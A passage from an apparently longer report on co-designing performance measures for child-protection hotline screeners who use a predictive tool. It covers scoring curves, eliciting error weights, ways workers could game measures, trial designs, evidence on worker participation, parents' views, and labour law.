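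The first two require someone to judge which cases were dangerous. Each month, two experienced colleagues reread a random sample of 100 reports as they stood at the time. They call a case dangerous if they think the child might have been at immediate risk, and a third colleague settles disagreements. The design team found no indicator of respect that it trusted, so it leaves that criterion to supervisors. It also records that the measures omit respect, because staff may put less effort into whatever isn't measured.

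The team did not count children who later came to harm, because harm also depends on investigators, services and courts. Pritchard (1994), in *Decomposing the Productivity Linkages Paradox*, argues that a measure meant to motivate people should cover only what they or their unit can control. The county still needs to count harm when it evaluates its whole child-protection programme, because a hotline's score can rise without any benefit to children. This could happen, for example, if screeners send more of the dangerous cases to investigators who have no time to visit them.

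David argues that workers are less likely to choose meaningless indicators because management has to approve the system. This safeguard works only if managers know the work well enough to recognise an easy indicator.

### Drawing a curve

The design team draws this curve for follow-up calls:

| Reports with a follow-up call | Points |
|---|---|
| 20% | −60 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 60% | +40 |
| 80% | +50 |
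| 100% | +20 |

The curve gives no points when screeners call the school about 40 percent of reports, a level the team considers acceptable. Going from 40 to 60 percent earns 40 points because those calls settle real doubts. The next 20 percentage points earn only 10, since fewer of those calls could change a decision. Above 80 percent the score falls, because screeners would be calling schools about reports they could already decide while other callers waited. If the team had scored every increase at the same rate as the first, calling about every report would have earned 120 points, and staff would have had a reason to make unnecessary calls.

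David gives the example of a vineyard, where producing more wine beyond some point adds no value and may lower the price. He also explains that a more important indicator gets a steeper curve. If the hotline awards 60 points for raising the share of urgent reports decided on time from 80 to 90 percent, staff can see that this improvement matters more than any number of extra calls.

The overall score is the sum of the points, so it can hide a problem in one area. A team with 40 points for its calls and −30 for its handling of urgent reports has a total of +10, which looks fine unless the reader also checks the separate score for urgent reports.

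### Weighing missed dangers against needless investigations

The first two indicators give the design team more trouble because investigating more families improves one and worsens the other, and few people can say how many needless investigations are as bad as one missed child. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, propose asking people which of two results they prefer instead. Their method, metric elicitation, uses these choices to infer how heavily a person weighs each kind of error. They meant it for deciding how to judge an algorithm, but a hotline could ask its staff similar questions about human decisions.

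The facilitator shows a screener five invented policies:

| Policy | Dangerous cases investigated | Safe cases closed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 75% |
| D | 55% | 90% |
| E | 0% | 100% |

The screener compares neighbouring policies in the list. If she weighs the errors consistently, her preference will rise to a peak and then fall. The method uses binary search to find the peak, keeping the half of the range that contains it after each round of questions. *Performance Metric Elicitation* uses four questions per round, but *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) shows that three are enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, five rounds narrow the range to less than 0.05, so she would answer at most 15 questions.

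This screener prefers B to A and C to D, and finds B and C equally good. Let w_D be the weight she puts on the percentage of dangerous cases handled correctly, and w_S the weight on safe cases. Then:

90 × w_D + 60 × w_S = 80 × w_D + 75 × w_S

This simplifies to 10 × w_D = 15 × w_S, so w_D is 1.5 times w_S. If the weights add up to 1, w_D is 0.6 and w_S is 0.4, and both policies score 78 out of 100. On a ProMES chart, the line for dangerous cases would be 1.5 times as steep as the line for safe ones.

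The ratio applies to percentages, which can mislead because there are far fewer dangerous cases than safe ones. If the sample contains 20 dangerous and 80 safe cases, moving from B to C means the hotline misses two more children in danger and spares 12 more families an investigation. The screener therefore treats one missed child as equal to six needless investigations. If only five of the 100 cases had been dangerous, the same answer would have equated one missed child with more than 28 needless investigations. A facilitator should show her the numbers of children and families as well as the percentages.

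She can also check her answer against the rule it implies. Someone who considers missing a child in danger six times as bad as a needless investigation should investigate whenever the chance of danger is at least one in seven. If that threshold seems far too high or too low to her, she may have misunderstood the questions.

The calculation assumes that the weights are constant, so missing a tenth child counts no more than missing the first. A screener who disagrees needs a nonlinear ProMES curve. The method also counts only the number of errors of each kind, so it treats missing a toddler with a broken arm the same as missing a teenager with an empty fridge. It tolerates inconsistent answers when two options are nearly equal, but assumes that people otherwise choose reliably. When Hiranandani and colleagues had a computer answer according to known weights, the method recovered them almost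 exactly, but people answer less predictably than the computer did.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test with people. Ten university graduates in their twenties chose between systems for diagnosing breast cancer, shown as charts of results for 100 patients. All ten thought it worse to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The researchers inferred from these choices how much weight each person gave to the two errors, and used the weights to predict 15 further choices. The predictions were right at least 87 percent of the time for nine people and 73 percent for the tenth.

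The paper doesn't compare these figures with a simpler prediction, such as one that gives everyone the same weights, which might have done almost as well. The participants' weights varied widely. Six of them weighted a missed cancer six or seven times as heavily as a false alarm, while the ratios for the other four ranged from about 2 to 31. Some wanted a description of what each error would mean for patients before they chose. A hotline could ask a caseworker to describe what a needless visit is like for the family, and have the design team discuss large differences between ratios before settling on one.

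### The attraction of a convenient substitute

The team's first two indicators take a lot of staff time to measure. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every file, reviewing 100 files a month takes 50 hours. An analyst may well point out that the county already records which children a court removes from home, and that using this record would take almost no time.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes similar pressures on people who decide what an algorithm should predict. The researchers interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about past projects and gave them a hypothetical one to work through. The data scientists usually had to represent a vague idea, such as a patient's need for care, with existing data. They tried to satisfy five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements.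 Only validity concerns whether the data capture the idea, so trying to satisfy the other four can make a measure represent it less well.

Applied to the hotline, the five criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Reviewers' judgement of danger | Removal within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: does it capture the idea? | Close to what screeners have to judge | Depends on the agency and the court, and looks much further ahead |
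| Simplicity: is it easy to define? | Needs written guidance and examples | A yes-or-no record |
| Predictability: can a model predict it? | Unknown | The existing tool already does |
| Portability: will it work elsewhere? | Reviewers in other counties may judge differently | Other counties keep similar records |
| Resources: what does it cost? | 50 hours a month | Almost nothing |

Removal is the best measure on every criterion except validity. An analyst who weighted the criteria equally would choose it, although screeners at the Allegheny hotline had objected to it for good reasons.

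When one outcome was inadequate, the data scientists sometimes replaced it with another or combined several into one. The hotline could combine removals, injuries and new reports. The combined measure would cover more kinds of harm, but a screener whose score fell would not know which kind had caused the drop. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists often recognised the flaws in their choices, and sometimes gave up a project when none of their options was good enough.

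Fifteen interviews can't show how common these compromises are, and nobody in the study was designing a measure of staff. When measuring staff, the hotline can ignore predictability, because it doesn't need a model to predict its reviewers' judgements. It could also save money by using a smaller sample, but the results would be less precise. Even 100 files contain only about 20 dangerous cases. If the team's true rate is 85 percent, the monthly figure will typically be about 8 points too high or too low, and a fall from 90 to 80 percent could easily be chance. The team should combine several months before drawing firm conclusions from a change, and scores for individual screeners would be even less reliable. If the county replaces an indicator to save money, it should tell the staff who chose it and give them a chance to object.

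### What a worker could do for the number alone

Before anyone uses a measure, the design team can ask what a worker would do if she cared only about her score. The following example applies this test to invented figures. Of 100 reports, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. The tool recommends investigating 30, of which 14 are dangerous. Courts will remove 15 of the children within two years, 12 of them from families the tool flagged. For simplicity, the example assumes that the screeners' decisions don't affect these removals.

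A careful screener investigates 18 of the dangerous cases and closes 60 of the safe ones. She overrides the tool 24 times, and her decisions match the removal record in 73 cases. The other rows show four ways to decide without thinking about the child, or to disguise a decision:

| Strategy | Override rate | Match with removal record | Dangerous cases investigated | Weighted review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
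| Careful screener | 24% | 73% | 90% | 84 |
| Accept all recommendations | 0% | 79% | 70% | 74 |
| Override 24 at random | 24% | 65% | 60% | 62 |
| Screen in everyone | 70% | 15% | 100% | 60 |
| Edit the inputs | 0% | 73% | 90% to 100% | 84 to 90 |

The weighted review score uses the weights from the screener's choices. It is 0.6 times the percentage of dangerous cases that the worker investigates plus 0.4 times the percentage of safe cases that she closes.

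If managers want few overrides, a worker can satisfy them by accepting every recommendation. If they expect her to override about a quarter, she can match the careful screener's rate by overriding at random. Judging workers against the removal record also rewards accepting every recommendation, because the tool predicts removals better than the careful screener does. If the agency judges a worker only on dangerous cases, she can score perfectly by investigating every family.

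All three of these strategies do worse than careful work on the weighted score, but a worker can still improve her measured results by editing the inputs. She makes the same decisions as the careful screener but changes what she enters, for example by leaving out a relative, until the tool agrees with her and her override rate falls to zero. If she also keeps the warning signs in her two missed cases out of the file, reviewers will count those cases as safe. They will then find 18 dangerous cases, all of which she investigated, and her score will rise to 90. Reviewers can make this harder by listening to recordings of some calls and comparing the entries with official records.

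The test can also reveal weights that lead to results nobody would accept. Screening in everyone finds two more dangerous cases than the careful screener does but adds 60 needless investigations, so it scores higher if one missed child counts for more than 30 needless investigations. Two of the ten people in Ali and colleagues' study weighted a missed cancer about 31 times as heavily as a false alarm. A hotline whose staff gave similar answers would have to decide whether it wanted to investigate every family or had asked the question badly.

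Designers will not think of every way to game a measure, so they should ask the people who do the job. The Wisconsin caseworkers who inflated assessment scores would probably have found the weakness in the payment rule quickly if asked. Still, the test shows only what screeners could do under a measure. Most of them care about more than their score, so the hotline has to try the measure to learn what they will do.

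### Checking decisions in a trial

A trial needs a way to judge decisions that doesn't rely on the new measure, because staff may raise their weighted review scores just by learning what their reviewers like to read. Reviewers from outside the hotline, who have no part in the monthly scores and can hear the calls, would judge the decisions more independently.

The reviewers should read decisions that agreed with the tool as well as overrides, without knowing which is which. The county can remove the tool's score, the screener's name and decision, and any later outcome from each file. It should also hide whether the screener was working under the new measure. It can then ask the reviewers what they would have done and compare their answers with what the screener did.

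Overrides are less common than agreements, so the county might sample 100 of each to learn enough about both. It then has to weight each group's result by that group's share of all decisions. Suppose overrides make up 24 percent of all decisions, and reviewers agree with 80 percent of the sampled overrides and 90 percent of the sampled agreements. The simple average is 85 percent, but the correct figure is 0.24 × 80 + 0.76 × 90, or 87.6 percent.

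Timing matters too, because people may behave differently in the first week of a new system than in the sixth month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects that a trial should separate. Their paper is about giving people a tool, but the same comparisons make sense for a new measure. Here are invented results for four groups of screeners:

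| Group | Decisions judged right in month six |
|---|---|
| Never under the new measure | 80% |
| Starts under it in month six | 86% |
| Under it since month one | 78% |
| Under it until month six, when the county withdraws it | 75% |

The immediate effect compares screeners who have just been given the measure with those who have never had it. Here it is a gain of 6 points, and a trial that ended after a month would have shown only this gain. The habituation effect compares screeners who have had the measure for a long time with those who have just been given it, and is a loss of 8 points. The two add up to the global effect, a loss of 2 points for screeners who have had the measure all along compared with those who have never had it. The skilling effect compares screeners who have just lost the measure with those who never had it. It is a loss of 5 points, which suggests that staff picked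 up bad habits that persist after the measure is removed.

Many trials of decision support tools randomize, case by case, whether to show the recommendation. The results can be wrong when earlier cases affect later ones. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people gradually agree with the tool more often, whether or not it is right. Suppose the tool is right 80 percent of the time and constant use eventually leads to 20 more agreements in every 100 decisions. Of these, 16 correct a mistake and 4 introduce one, a net gain of 12 right decisions. A trial that shows the recommendation in only half of the cases gives people half the exposure, so the gain is about 6 and the trial understates the benefit of constant use. If people instead lose patience with the tool's mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit. A hotline that graded a random half of each screener's reports could have a similar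 problem, because habits from the graded half would affect her other decisions.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. A trial with five periods, for example, needs ten groups. One has the tool throughout, one never has it, four start using it at different times, and four begin with it and lose it at different times.

This design would be hard for a hotline to carry out. The 13 Allegheny staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed would have been barely enough for one person per group. They also discussed scores with one another, but the design assumes that participants don't influence each other. When participants do, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites instead of individuals, so a county would need several other hotlines to take part. The method also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial.

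This design might not be the best choice for every purpose, even in a large trial. It avoids the bias of case-by-case assignment, but its estimates vary more by chance. In simulations where decision-makers increasingly agreed with the tool, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only with more than about 175 decision-makers when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. For smaller trials, the paper suggests considering a simpler design that gives some people the tool throughout and others never. That design can't separate the tool's immediate effect from habituation, but a county with a few partner hotlines could use it to compare a new measure with an old one.

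A single hotline can calculate the new measure for several months before showing it to anyone, then introduce it and keep sending decisions to outside reviewers well after the novelty has worn off. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out why an effect fades, and screeners could say whether they had stopped checking files or started writing for their reviewers. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a new supervisor or an unusually busy winter. But if the hotline's score keeps rising while the outside reviewers see no improvement, staff have probably learned to satisfy the measure without making better decisions.

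## What worker participation achieves, and who else needs a say

Most research on measures designed with workers comes from programmes to raise productivity, and most of it did not involve algorithms. The results are encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the workers' participation. A measure that suits the workers may be unfair to the families they make decisions about.

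### Evidence from other workplaces

The largest body of evidence concerns ProMES, in which workers and managers choose indicators together and the unit then gets regular feedback on them. *The productivity measurement and enhancement system* (Pritchard, Harrell and colleagues, 2008) combined 83 field studies and found large improvements in productivity across many kinds of work. Some of the gains lasted for years. Their size varied partly with the quality of the feedback and with how closely the unit followed the original method. Pritchard developed ProMES, so studies by independent researchers would strengthen the evidence.

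A Dutch drinks manufacturer tried something similar with the 34 technicians who maintained its eight bottling lines. *Why do employees take more initiatives to improve their performance* (Groen, Wouters and Wilderom, 2012) describes the project, which the researchers helped to run and studied for 16 months. Working in four groups, the technicians wrote down ideas for improvement, added to each other's notes, and then agreed on what to measure, with a formula and a target. Between sessions, a researcher built prototypes from the company's records so the technicians had real figures to criticise.

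| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Under-filled bottles rejected, line 4 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Under-filled bottles rejected, line 2 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Water use | 0.5% below target | 18% below target |
| Compressed air use | 0.1% below target | 14% below target, leaving out April 2009 |

The targets for water and air account for the factory's output. The technicians on line 4 cut their rejections after seeing that other lines did better, but rejections on line 2 roughly doubled over the same period. Both changes are statistically significant. A fault on line 1 distorted the April figure for compressed air, and the average saving including April is only about 4 percent.

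The new measures may not have caused all of the improvement. In October 2008 the company announced that it would cut 10 percent of its jobs, including about 11 of the 39 in maintenance, so the technicians had another reason to try harder. There was also no similar department without the new measures to use as a comparison.

Wouters and Wilderom (2008), in *Developing performance measurement systems as enabling formalization*, followed a logistics department for three years and surveyed 42 employees twice. Employees were more likely to see performance measures as a help with their work, and less as a way for senior managers to control them, when the measures built on existing know-how and the department tested and revised them. *Enabling performance measurement in a small professional service* reports that staff at a small firm shared more knowledge and better understood how to apply the firm's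 strategy after helping to develop the firm's measures. Neither study shows that anyone made better decisions about individual cases.

### Separating participation from feedback and targets

Besides taking part in the design, workers in these projects got regular figures on their results and often a target. Either of these might have improved performance without any co-design.

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) analysed 607 results from research on feedback. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. *The Effects of Psychologically Based Intervention Programs on Worker Productivity* (Guzzo, Jette and Katzell, 1985) found that 11 types of workplace programme raised productivity by nearly half a standard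 deviation on average. A gain of that size after a co-design project would therefore not show that co-design works better than other programmes.

The evidence from the bottling plant on whether participation helps is mixed. Line 5 used about 10,600 cubic metres of compressed air a month although it rarely ran. When the technicians and their manager discussed the figure, they realised that the line must be leaking, and its air use fell by almost half. The same figure would have revealed the leak even if an accountant had designed the measure. The technicians had helped to design the energy measures, but this was not enough. The measures as a whole led to little improvement until the technicians learned that the department's energy cost as much as ten full-time employees.

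But one technician said the most important thing about the measures was that they let technicians show management why line 4's filling station needed work. Their manager then gave them more time and money for it. Without a say in the measures, the technicians might never have had the figure they needed to make that case.

Groen and colleagues ask whether measures imposed from above would have worked as well. Answering this requires comparison groups, which are rare. In *The Control Group and Meta-Analysis*, Hunter, Jensen and Rodgers (2014) found that 78 of 710 studies across ten areas of research on organisations were before-and-after studies with a control group, including nine of 60 on participation in decisions and five of 28 on feedback. They did not choose the areas systematically, so the overall share is only a rough guide.

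Their reasoning about control groups is simple. Let R be the effect of the programme and E the effect of everything else that changed. A unit with the programme improves by R + E and a matching unit without it improves by E, so the difference between them is R. A trial of co-design would need more groups because R has several parts. Here are invented results for four groups of hotlines:

| Hotlines | Rise in decisions judged right |
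|---|---|
| No new measure | 2 points |
| Feedback on a measure that managers designed | 5 points |
| Feedback on a measure that workers elsewhere designed | 7 points |
| Feedback on a measure that their own workers designed | 8 points |

In this example, feedback on the managers' measure adds 3 points, using workers' knowledge to improve the measure adds 2 more, and taking part adds only 1. A county with these results could borrow a good measure from its neighbours and get 5 of the 6 points without holding any workshops. If workers' knowledge added nothing and taking part added 3 points instead, a borrowed measure would do no better than the managers' own.

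None of this research tested whether co-designed measures help people follow good recommendations and reject bad ones. The bottling technicians also had an advantage over screeners, because a water meter shows whether they have saved water and nobody disputes that saving it is good. If taking part makes workers more committed to a measure, it could do harm when the measure is wrong, because screeners who helped to write it may sincerely try to score well on a measure they might otherwise have resented and ignored.

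### Objections to giving workers a say

Workers might choose measures that lighten their load or protect them from blame. A hotline team, for example, could measure how quickly it decides reports but not whether anyone checked the facts. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on workshops in which workers worried that people would blame them for disagreeing with a predictive tool if a child then died.

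Leaving workers out doesn't remove self-interest from the design, though, because managers have interests too, as NaviHealth's target for nursing-home stays showed. A mixed design team and outside reviewers offer some protection against either side's self-interest. The bottling technicians agreed to count their own department's waste, which is some evidence that workers will choose measures that expose problems. But the researchers had promised that managers would not use the figures to evaluate the technicians.

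Workers, like peer reviewers, can also share a blind spot. If every screener at a hotline assumes that reports from one school are exaggerated, they may write that assumption into their definition of a good decision, and more workshops with the same people would only make them more confident in it. The agency can bring in outside reviewers and check whether decisions that treat similar families differently score well on the new measure.

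Participation takes time, and the resulting measures may never be used. The four groups at the bottling plant spent 33 hours in design sessions. Nineteen of those hours went to the groups on planned maintenance and machine failures, whose measures the company never used. Its software couldn't produce the figures, and higher management would not pay to change the software, although managers had repeatedly called both subjects vital. An agency can avoid some of this waste by checking what data it has, and what it is willing to pay for, before it invites workers to take part.

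The same episode shows how much power managers can keep. The head of bottling chose the four subjects before the technicians met, and higher management then decided which measures it would pay for. The technicians had real influence, but only between those two decisions. Someone has to answer to the public for a child-protection hotline, so its managers can reasonably insist on making the final decision. They can still tell workers at the start which questions are open, and give written reasons when they reject a choice the workers made.

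### What parents want from the people who judge them

Some disagreements won't come up if only workers and managers take part. Stapleton and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people who had been through the child-welfare system or worked in or around it. At least 14 were parents affected by the system, some of whom now worked as advocates for others. Two workshops were for parents only, to avoid conflicts and power imbalances.

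Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive tools would lead to better results and five agreed. Many wanted agencies to use the data instead to evaluate themselves, their workers, their services and the people who report families. One participant with 31 years in the system argued that six earlier cases on a family's record meant the agency had failed to help six times. By this reasoning, a repeat report is evidence against the agency, but the first Allegheny tool treated it as an outcome to predict about the family.

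The parents also described what an investigation can do to a family. One had called a domestic violence hotline for help. Child-protection workers investigated her, and she lost her child to foster care. Another said workers undressed her child and searched her kitchen cabinets. A design team that thinks of a needless investigation as a brief, awkward visit will give it too little weight against a missed danger. The team is unlikely to learn about these harms from screeners, who never make the visits.

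Workers and parents agreed more often than the researchers expected. In one workshop, all four participants were child protection workers who thought that abolishing the system would be best. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it instead. The researchers acknowledge that workers with these views may have been more likely to volunteer. The workshops also included few people who had grown up in foster care and no children. Someone an agency had left in a dangerous home might be much more worried about missed cases than these parents were.

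A smaller study found disagreement among both workers and parents. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social workers or social work students and four parents. They showed each person 14 pairs of invented reports and asked whether a fair algorithm should treat the two alike or prioritize one. All 12 agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When the reports differed only in the child's age, six prioritized the younger child and five wanted equal treatment.

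Cheng and colleagues found no clear difference between the social workers' and parents' views on fairness. With four parents, they could have detected only a very large difference, and for ethical reasons they did not interview parents who had dealt with Allegheny County's child-welfare system. The disagreements within each group are more informative. Two of the four parents and two of the eight social workers rejected the idea that a fair algorithm must be equally accurate for different groups, such as boys and girls. One parent or hotline screener on a design team therefore can't speak for all the others.

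### When workers and families disagree

Cheng and colleagues mention two ways to settle disagreements, discussion and voting. One voting method, the Borda rule, gives each option points according to where people rank it. Suppose 11 people rank three answers to the question of how many needless investigations are as bad as one missed child:

| Ranking, from best to worst | People |
|---|---|
| 20, 6, 2 | 4 |
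| 6, 20, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 6, 20 | 5 |

Each person's first choice gets two points and their second gets one. The middle answer, 6, wins with 13 points against 10 for each of the others, although only two people put it first. But if the agency invites four more people who prefer 20, with 6 as their second choice, 20 wins by 18 points to 17. Whoever chooses the participants can therefore decide the result of a vote that still looks fair.

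Discussion is a better place to start because some conflicts turn out to be about facts. Screeners may value a phone call to the child's school because it settles doubts about a report. A parent may object that the school now knows about the report and will treat the family differently. In the workshops, one parent warned that such stigma makes families hide their problems when they need help. The team could ask families whether these calls have harmed them, then give points only for calls that settle something the records can't. That would be a better measure than either group had proposed.

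Other conflicts remain after everyone agrees on the facts. Workers have the best claim to decide whether a measure fits the job and whether they can control the result. They have a much weaker claim to decide how many families should be investigated to protect one child, because the harm from a needless investigation or an unprotected child falls on other people. In a public agency, officials whom voters can remove should make that choice after hearing from workers, parents and adults who were in care as children. Stapleton and colleagues point to a possible model in proposed local laws that would require elected representatives to approve surveillance technology before an agency uses it.

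Even then, families may want changes that no measure of workers can provide. Participants in the workshops also asked for smaller caseloads, better training and money paid directly to families. Parents have little say if a hotline responds to these requests with a new scorecard.

### Learning or appraisal

The parents want to hold workers to account, but workers seem most willing to help design measures that support their work. *A developmental approach to performance measures* (Wouters, 2009) distinguishes measures that mainly serve senior managers as tools of control from those that support the people who run day-to-day operations. The bottling plant's measures were supportive, and part of their appeal was that they let managers praise good work. Before the project, technicians had complained that they heard from management only when something went wrong.

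An agency should use a measure only for learning while the measure is new or each worker has too few relevant cases. Suppose reviewers find five dangerous cases among the reports they sample from one screener in a year. If she missed one, she scores 80 percent, and a second miss would lower her score to 60. That score is too unstable for an appraisal, but she and her colleagues can learn a lot from reading the case she missed. They will discuss it more honestly if admitting a mistake doesn't affect her pay or chances of promotion.

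Appraising workers requires stronger evidence. A worker's score should depend mostly on things they control, cover enough cases to separate skill from luck, and agree with what outside reviewers find. The worker also needs a way to challenge it. Few of the measures a hotline could design would meet all these conditions for individual screeners, though some might work for a whole team.

People should still answer for bad decisions. A manager doesn't need a score to act on a serious failure, such as closing a grave allegation without trying to check it. The manager can act after reading the file and hearing the worker's account. The agency should decide in advance which failures will lead to a formal review and tell staff, so that they know what the promise to use a measure for learning does and doesn't protect.

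Workers can easily lose trust in promises of this kind. The drinks company announced its job cuts only a few months after the researchers told technicians that the measures were not for evaluating them. Nothing in the study suggests that managers used the figures to choose whom to dismiss. But a technician might well wonder whether they did, and the next time someone asked her to help measure her own mistakes, she might not mention the worst ones.

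### Legal rights to a say

In some countries, the law gives workers influence over measures, so they don't have to rely on a manager's goodwill. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires employers to get the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before adopting general principles for appraising staff. The council also has a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which could include a dashboard of override rates. The act doesn't cover public authorities, whose staff have separate councils under other laws. Dutch law also gives works councils a right of consent over appraisal schemes.

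The European Union's AI Act gives workers less say. It classes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but it doesn't give them a vote. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They may not cover a simple count of overrides, because a spreadsheet that adds up overrides is probably not an AI system under the Act.

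The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further. It requires platforms to explain their automated monitoring and decision systems and to consult workers' representatives before introducing them or making major changes. The representatives also take part in an evaluation of the systems' effects at least every two years. But the directive only covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, so it excludes most nurses and benefits caseworkers.

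None of these laws covers the screeners in Allegheny County, who would need a union contract or the county's agreement to get similar rights. The works council rights and the directive's consultation rules also give families no say in how an agency grades the person who decides their case.
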